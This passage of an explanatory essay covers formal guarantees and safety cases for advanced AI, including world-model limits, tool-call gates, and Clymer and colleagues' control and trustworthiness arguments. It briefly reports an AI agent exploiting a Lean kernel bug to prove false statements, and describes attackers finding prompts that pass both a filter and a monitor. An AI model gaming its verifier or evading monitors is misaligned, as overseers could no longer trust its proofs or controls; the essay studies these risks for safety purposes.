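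A stronger proof can't make up for a poor world model. Suppose a proof bounds the probability of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and proving one in a billion instead would hardly change it. Kang and Kim add that an adversary will test whether the model matches the deployed system.

Progress in AI has mainly helped with the third part. Kang and Kim recount that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, by a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Finding a proof may therefore soon be a much smaller obstacle than deciding what to prove. But capable AI systems can also attack the verifier. One agent turned a bug in Lean's kernel into two ways of proving a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed that bug and others that AI testing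 exposed.

Supporters can reply that an inexact world model is enough if it allows for a range of possibilities that includes the real one. Engineers do this when they prove safety for larger disturbances than they expect. The approach works when the range is narrow enough to permit some useful actions. A model that allowed for every possible reaction a reader might have to a chatbot would probably rule out the chatbot saying anything.

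Another reply is to limit the guarantee to systems where a good model exists. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, breaks such a proof into three steps:

1. The network has some property as a function on lists of numbers.
2. This implies a property of the network together with the code that translates real inputs into numbers and its outputs back.
3. That in turn implies the safety property of the whole system.

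In her example, a network controls a car that follows another one. The first step shows that the network always brakes hard enough when the gap is greater than the braking distance. The second step only has to account for rescaling speeds and distances, and the third uses the equations of motion to show that the cars never collide. For a language model, the second step has to connect regions of embeddings with the meanings of sentences, which the embedding gap makes difficult.

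A gate on an agent's tool calls avoids the first two steps, because a rule such as a daily limit on payments holds whatever the language model produces. The specification is exact, and the world model only has to cover the payment system. The guarantee still requires that no action can bypass the gate. Kang and Kim note that engineers can check this directly if they can list every route from the agent to the outside, but otherwise proving it is as hard as proving that the agent itself is safe.

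This reply is the most practical because such gates already exist, but it covers only harm that an exact rule can exclude. A gate can restrict who receives an agent's emails but can't guarantee that an email to a permitted recipient is honest. How far guaranteed safety can extend to advanced AI therefore depends partly on how many of the worst outcomes require an action that such a rule can block.

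### Safety cases

Developers have to decide whether to release a system even when most of their evidence falls short of proof. A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system, used in a particular setting, is unlikely to cause serious harm. Six industries in the UK already use such arguments. Clymer and colleagues adapt the idea to advanced AI in six steps:

1. Describe the whole system, including its monitors and staff, and the decision to be made.
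2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as how secure the servers are.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Estimate the risk that each part causes an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Estimate the risk from parts acting together.

The second step deals with part of the specification problem, because "the weights leave the server" is much closer to a checkable event than "catastrophe". It also introduces the risk that the list of outcomes is incomplete.

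The evidence for steps 5 and 6 can take four forms. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the outcome even without restrictions. A control argument is that the existing safeguards would prevent it from doing so. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI would not cause the outcome even if it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on trustworthiness and deference arguments as AI becomes more capable.

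Certificates can support some of these arguments. A proof about a gate on tool calls supports a control argument, and Clymer and colleagues list formal certification of the AI itself as one way to argue that it is trustworthy. The other evidence can address questions that a proof leaves open, such as whether the gate's operators can keep an attacker from changing its rules.

Adding the probabilities of unacceptable outcomes gives an upper limit on the total risk, whether or not the outcomes are related. Suppose the acceptable risk over the period of use is 0.1%, an example figure from Clymer and colleagues. If a safety case identifies three unacceptable outcomes and limits each to 0.03%, the total is at most 0.09%. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is less reliable because their errors may be related. If a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks and their errors are independent,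 both miss the same attack only once in 10,000 times. But an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the filter may well find that it also gets past the monitor, particularly if both use similar language models. Control arguments therefore assume that some users and AI systems will follow the best strategy available to them.

The developers rely on a red team to find that strategy, and the team may miss it. Parts of a safety case thus rest on unsuccessful searches, even where other parts rest on proofs. Clymer and colleagues rate 16 kinds of argument for how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none gets the highest rating on all three.

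They recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and that auditors keep checking the safety case after release. If new evidence undermines the safety case, the auditors should be able to withdraw its approval.
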